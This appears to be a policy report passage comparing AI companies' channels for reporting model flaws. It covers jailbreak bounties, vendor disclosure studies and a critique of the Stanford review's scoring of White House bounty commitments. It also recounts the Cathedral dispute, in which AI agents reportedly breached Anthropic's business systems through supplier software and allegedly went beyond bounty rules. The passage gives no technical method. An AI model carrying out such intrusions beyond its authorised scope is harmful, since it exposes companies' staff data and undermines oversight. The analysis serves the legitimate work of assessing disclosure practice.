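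Part of this already exists in an early form. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, a center that has coordinated fixes for software vulnerabilities since 1988. How useful it is will depend on whether AI companies respond to the reports.

### How Anthropic's channels compare

The most direct test of whether anyone answers dates from February 2024, when Adam Jones, acting in a personal capacity, reviewed companies' reporting processes and sent them test reports. He covered both security and model vulnerabilities and scored each company out of 20. Anthropic got 13. Google and Nvidia got 20, Microsoft 18, Inflection 16, Meta 14, OpenAI 12 and Amazon 6.

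A company could earn 17 points just by listing a contact email and responding to queries, so Anthropic must have lost points on at least one of these. Companies generally did worse on model vulnerabilities than on security, and those that handled both through one process tended to score higher. Anthropic's current policy separates the two. Jones also found a press contact for every company within minutes, which suggests that the companies knew how to publish a usable address when they wanted to.

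Jones's test drew on the White House commitments and on requests from the British government, which had asked for clear, public processes for reporting model vulnerabilities. Those requests are closer to what he measured than the White House commitment to offer bounties or prizes, so a low score doesn't mean a company broke its promise to the White House. Anthropic's current policy is also a year newer than his test.

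Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, compared the written rules of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no reporting channel at 36 percent of the companies, and only 18 percent explicitly mentioned AI flaws. Of the 11 policies that addressed jailbreaks, only three accepted reports of them. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely.

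Anthropic compares well with that field. Piao and colleagues list it among nine "active supporters" of AI flaw reports, partly because it said it actively sought reports on model safety. But its treatment of most uninvited jailbreak reports looks much more like that of the companies they call "back channel", which exclude AI flaws from their main programs but accept them by email without a reward.

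Safe harbor clauses appeared in 67 percent of the policies that mentioned AI and 18 percent of the others. These figures count every policy with such a clause, whether or not the clause protects people who test models. Anthropic's clause shows why that difference matters.

In a 2025 comparison of seven AI companies, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades such companies on safety, found that Anthropic was the only one paying for universal jailbreaks. It also found that OpenAI had offered safety researchers early access to models without announcing any payment, and that xAI and Zhipu AI had no program.

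Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic ranked first overall in the summer 2026 index, with a C+. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that it also received a C+ for risk assessment, level with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that this grade means "little external input", among other weaknesses. The grade covers much more than reporting channels, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic treats an individual report.

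### The Cathedral dispute

A dispute arose in October 2026 over where permitted research ends. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, reported that its AI agents had gotten into Anthropic's internal business systems. Abdullahi (2026) wrote in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that the agents used third-party software and needed less than 12 hours.

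*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) summarizes a draft report in which Cathedral says its AI agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, but said Cathedral had not reached customer conversations, source code or model weights. In a statement quoted in Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic aprovechando fallos* (2026), the company said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had blocked access the same day.

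*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese account of the Washington Post's reporting, adds Anthropic's claim that Cathedral spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to products from Anthropic's suppliers. If so, the 12-hour figure may leave out much of Cathedral's effort. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of not fully following the bounty's rules, not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems, and exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice.

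Anthropic would have a strong case under the Responsible Disclosure Policy, which excludes suppliers' systems and tells researchers not to read communications unless they come across them by accident. But Cathedral was working under the bounty, which offers a small payment for some flaws that a third party fixes, so suppliers' flaws may be relevant to it. The news reports do not identify the rule that Anthropic believes Cathedral broke. Anthropic also cannot give researchers permission to attack another company's software, so anyone who follows a flaw from Anthropic's systems into a supplier's takes a risk.

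Both companies had reasons to present the episode favorably, since Cathedral sells security tools to businesses and the government and Anthropic has customers to reassure. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the coding company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the Post's request. According to 凤凰网, he thought Cathedral had found significant problems and Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. He also thought the risk from connected software was difficult for every company.

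The findings can be valuable even if Cathedral broke the rules. None of these reports mentions a legal threat from Anthropic, but Cathedral has raised $160 million and could afford to defend itself. An independent researcher facing the same accusation would depend much more on safe harbor. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic would both make the accusation and decide whether safe harbor applied.

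## How the Stanford review arrived at full marks

Wang and colleagues turned the fourth commitment into two yes-or-no tests and gave Anthropic a point for each, citing the same August 2024 announcement for both. The announcement easily supports one point, but the case for two is weaker because it depends on reading the criteria generously and treating the promise's two alternatives as separate duties.

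### Who did the scoring, and how

This report calls the paper "the Stanford review" for convenience, though only two of its four authors, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, were at Stanford. Jennifer Wang was at Brown and Kayla Huang was at Harvard. Wang and colleagues released a first version in August 2025 and published the paper that October in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society.

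The Stanford researchers scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, two to seven per commitment, each using the White House's own words. A company got 1 on an indicator if the researchers found public documents showing that it had done what was required, and 0 if they didn't. A 0 can therefore mean either that the company didn't do what was required or that the researchers found no public evidence that it had.

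The reviewers began with each company's main publications, such as model documentation, safety policies and bug bounty pages. They then used a script that searched Perplexity, an AI search engine, for what each company had done on each indicator since the beginning of 2023, and they checked the documents it returned. They counted only information the companies had deliberately released by December 31, 2024, which excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis.

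The search period began more than six months before the July 2023 promise, so a company could earn a point for something it was already doing. Wang and colleagues recommend progress reports, which would also clarify whether companies had changed their behavior.

Two of the authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, supporting each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent, which the paper describes as substantial agreement. That seems a little generous. Companies met about half of the indicators overall, so two people guessing at that rate would have agreed on roughly 240, and 363 is about halfway from there to 480. All four authors discussed the 117 scores on which the two disagreed until they settled on each one.

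The Stanford researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. They also refined their criteria as disagreements arose, so the cases being scored partly shaped the criteria. The published tables give only final scores, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic's bounties were among the disputed cases.

### What Anthropic had to show

The indicator "Establish bounties, contests, or prizes" (the bounty indicator) has several conditions:

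- The program must encourage people to responsibly disclose model vulnerabilities and safety issues. A general company-wide bounty does not count.
- People outside the company must be able to take part.
- The program must cover the company's flagship model or AI system.
- The company must publish enough for the public to gauge the program's activities and learn how to participate.

The reviewers gave Anthropic this point because it ran an invite-only bounty for model safety issues.

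The indicator "Include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs" (the expansion indicator) is easier to satisfy. The reviewers give the point if a company extends an existing bounty to more parts of its flagship model or more categories of vulnerability. Anthropic got the point for adding a program on universal jailbreaks.

The reviewers awarded both points based on the same Anthropic announcement, which describes two bounty programs. It covers the original program in one sentence and spends most of the rest on the August 2024 program. The reviewers seem to have based the bounty point on the original program and the expansion point on the new one.

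### Does the announcement meet the criteria?

Inviting outside researchers satisfies the condition on outside participation, at least as the reviewers wrote it, because they required only that a company let some outsiders in. Researchers could also apply to join the August 2024 bounty, but Anthropic offered no similar way to request a place in the original one.

Whether the bounty covered the flagship model is harder to establish. For Anthropic, the reviewers chose the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its flagship at the end of 2024. Anthropic didn't name a model in the announcement. Its original bounty covered "our publicly released AI models", which would include Claude 3.5 Sonnet if the program was still running by then. Participants in the August 2024 bounty tested safeguards on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Anthropic published that detail in 2025, after the reviewers' cutoff. Even so, the condition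 can be met by covering an AI "system" instead of a model, and a safeguard that filters a model's answers is arguably part of the system.

It is most doubtful that Anthropic met the condition on public information. The announcement gave the new bounty's top reward, the kind of jailbreak that would qualify and how to apply, but little about the program's activities, which had not started. Anthropic disclosed even less about the original bounty. The reviewers' explanation suggests that they awarded the bounty point for that original program. If so, Anthropic probably should not have received the point under a strict reading.

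The point would be easier to justify if it were based on the August 2024 bounty, which had a published way to take part and a stated reward, but then one program would earn both points.

Adding universal jailbreaks to Anthropic's model safety bounty counts as an expansion under the reviewers' criteria, because the undeployed safeguards were a new component to test. Universal jailbreaks were less clearly a new category of vulnerability, since the original bounty already paid for safety issues in general. The change fits the White House's wording even less well. The White House asked companies to include AI systems in their existing bounties, presumably the ordinary kind for software bugs, but Anthropic's bounty had been about AI from the start.

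The reviewers were stricter with Anthropic elsewhere. They did not award it a point for limiting access to model weights, because the company described its access controls without saying specifically that they applied to weights. If they had read the condition on public information that literally, they might well have withheld the bounty point too.

### The case for yes-or-no scores and public evidence

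Wang and colleagues chose yes-or-no scores to divide broad promises into criteria that a scorer could decide. They argue that narrow criteria leave less room for personal judgment, and that a scorer can focus more easily on a choice between 0 and 1. They concede that such scores may leave out valuable information, but note that people can combine many small indicators into a more detailed measure.

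That answer works better for the commitment on public reporting, which has seven indicators, than for the fourth commitment, which has two. Anthropic scored 2 on the fourth commitment with invite-only bounties and no published results by the cutoff. A company with an open bounty, published payments and a record of fixes would get the same score, because there is no further indicator to distinguish them.

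The wording of the promise gives less support to the rule on public evidence. The fourth commitment doesn't require companies to publish anything, so a company could keep it fully and still score 0. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it is reasonable to judge the companies on what they disclose because they made high-profile public promises and have spoken in favor of transparency. They also consider the rule fair because each company controls what it publishes.

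The Stanford researchers believe most companies could reveal more without harming their finances, reputation or security. They point out that a company has a natural reason to advertise a bounty, since publicity should bring in more reports. This argument is persuasive for an open bounty, which can't attract people who have never heard of it, but less so for one that recruits by invitation, as Anthropic's original program did.

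The rule can also help a company. Because the reviewers excluded outside analysis, they did not use participants' accounts of how Anthropic handled reports or whether it paid promptly, and Anthropic's own description of its programs was enough for full marks.

### How the other companies did

| Companies | Bounty indicator | Expansion indicator | Score for the fourth commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
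| Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta | No | Yes | 50% |
| Inflection | Yes | No | 50% |
| Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | No | No | 0% |

The average was 34.4 percent, lower than for any of the other seven commitments except protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues found this especially surprising because of the incentive to advertise. The low average fits an earlier check by Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review, who in 2024 asked the first seven signatories about their progress and heard from six. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her article, she found less evidence of progress on outside reporting than on red-teaming or watermarking.

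Like Anthropic, OpenAI got its two points from one document, its 2023 announcement of a bug bounty. The reviewers credited OpenAI with launching a bounty program for its systems and with expanding the program to include model issues.

Salesforce received no credit, even though it had a bug bounty and said publicly that it encouraged outside discovery of flaws. The reviewers found that the program was meant to prevent AI-powered cyber threats, but that Salesforce did not specify whether it covered the company's own AI systems. A bounty program can help a company defend its website against attackers who use AI, yet not pay people who find flaws in the company's chatbot.

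Adobe got a point for expanding its bug bounty to Firefly, its image generator. Salesforce may have accepted reports about its AI in practice, but the rule on public evidence required it to say so in writing.

Apple had also expanded its bounty, but only to the computing system it built for AI processing. The reviewers decided that this did not include the AI itself. Scale AI had offered prizes for difficult questions for an AI test called Humanity's Last Exam. The reviewers gave no credit for this because the contest was not designed to encourage people to disclose unsafe behavior or other weaknesses.

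Neither indicator measures legal protection, so a company could threaten researchers and still get full marks for its bounty.

### Changes between versions

The text of the review's first version gave Anthropic 83.3 percent overall, or 25 of 30 points. The revised version gives it 80.0 percent, or 24 points. Anthropic still has both points for the fourth commitment in the revised table, so the drop did not come from there. The six indicators it fails in that table concern access to model weights, its trust and safety team, privacy, and the three parts of the commitment on society's greatest challenges.

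Some other figures don't match. The average score across all companies is 54 percent in the summary of the published paper, 53.3 percent in its results and 52 percent in the summary on the conference's website. The individual scores in the revised table average 52 percent.

The average score for protecting model weights is similarly given as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. The higher figure appears to come from an earlier decision to give Palantir full marks by default, on the grounds that it does not develop frontier models. The average is 22.9 percent if Palantir scores 100 percent and about 17 percent if it scores zero, as it does in the revised table.

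These look like editing mistakes and do not affect the result for outside reporting. Three companies scored 100 percent, five scored 50 and eight scored zero, for an average of 34.4 percent.

### What the "or" does to the scores

A company could keep the fourth commitment by doing either of two things, but the reviewers required both for full marks. In their list of indicators, the excerpt for the expansion indicator replaces the other option and the word "or" with an ellipsis, so the remaining option looks like a separate requirement.

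This approach has some merit. The reviewers wanted their criteria to reflect the goals behind the commitments as well as the wording, and a company that does both things probably hears about more flaws. But it meant that Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta lost a point for not doing something they had never promised.

A simple correction is to replace the two indicators with one that a company passes by doing either. Eight of the 16 companies then pass, and the average for outside reporting rises from 34.4 to 50 percent. This moves the commitment from second lowest to above red-teaming, which averages about 35 percent. So about a quarter of the apparent shortfall comes from how the reviewers divided the promise, and the rest comes from the eight companies that got no credit for either option.

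The correction also changes the overall scores, because there are now 29 indicators instead of 30.

| Company | Published overall score | Score with one either-or test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25/30 (83.3%) | 24/29 (82.8%) |
| Anthropic | 24/30 (80.0%) | 23/29 (79.3%) |
| Google | 23/30 (76.7%) | 23/29 (79.3%) |
| Microsoft | 22/30 (73.3%) | 21/29 (72.4%) |
| Amazon | 20/30 (66.7%) | 20/29 (69.0%) |
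| Meta | 20/30 (66.7%) | 20/29 (69.0%) |
| Adobe | 11/30 (36.7%) | 11/29 (37.9%) |
| Inflection | 11/30 (36.7%) | 11/29 (37.9%) |

Anthropic's score falls by less than one percentage point, but that is enough to put it in a tie with Google for second place. Anthropic loses one of its two points for outside reporting, while Google keeps its only point.

Wang and colleagues released their scores and evidence partly so that others could apply different criteria. Under the either-or test, Anthropic would keep its full marks for the fourth commitment even if the reviewers withdrew the more doubtful of its two points. Amazon would also get full marks, although it had no separate bounty for AI.
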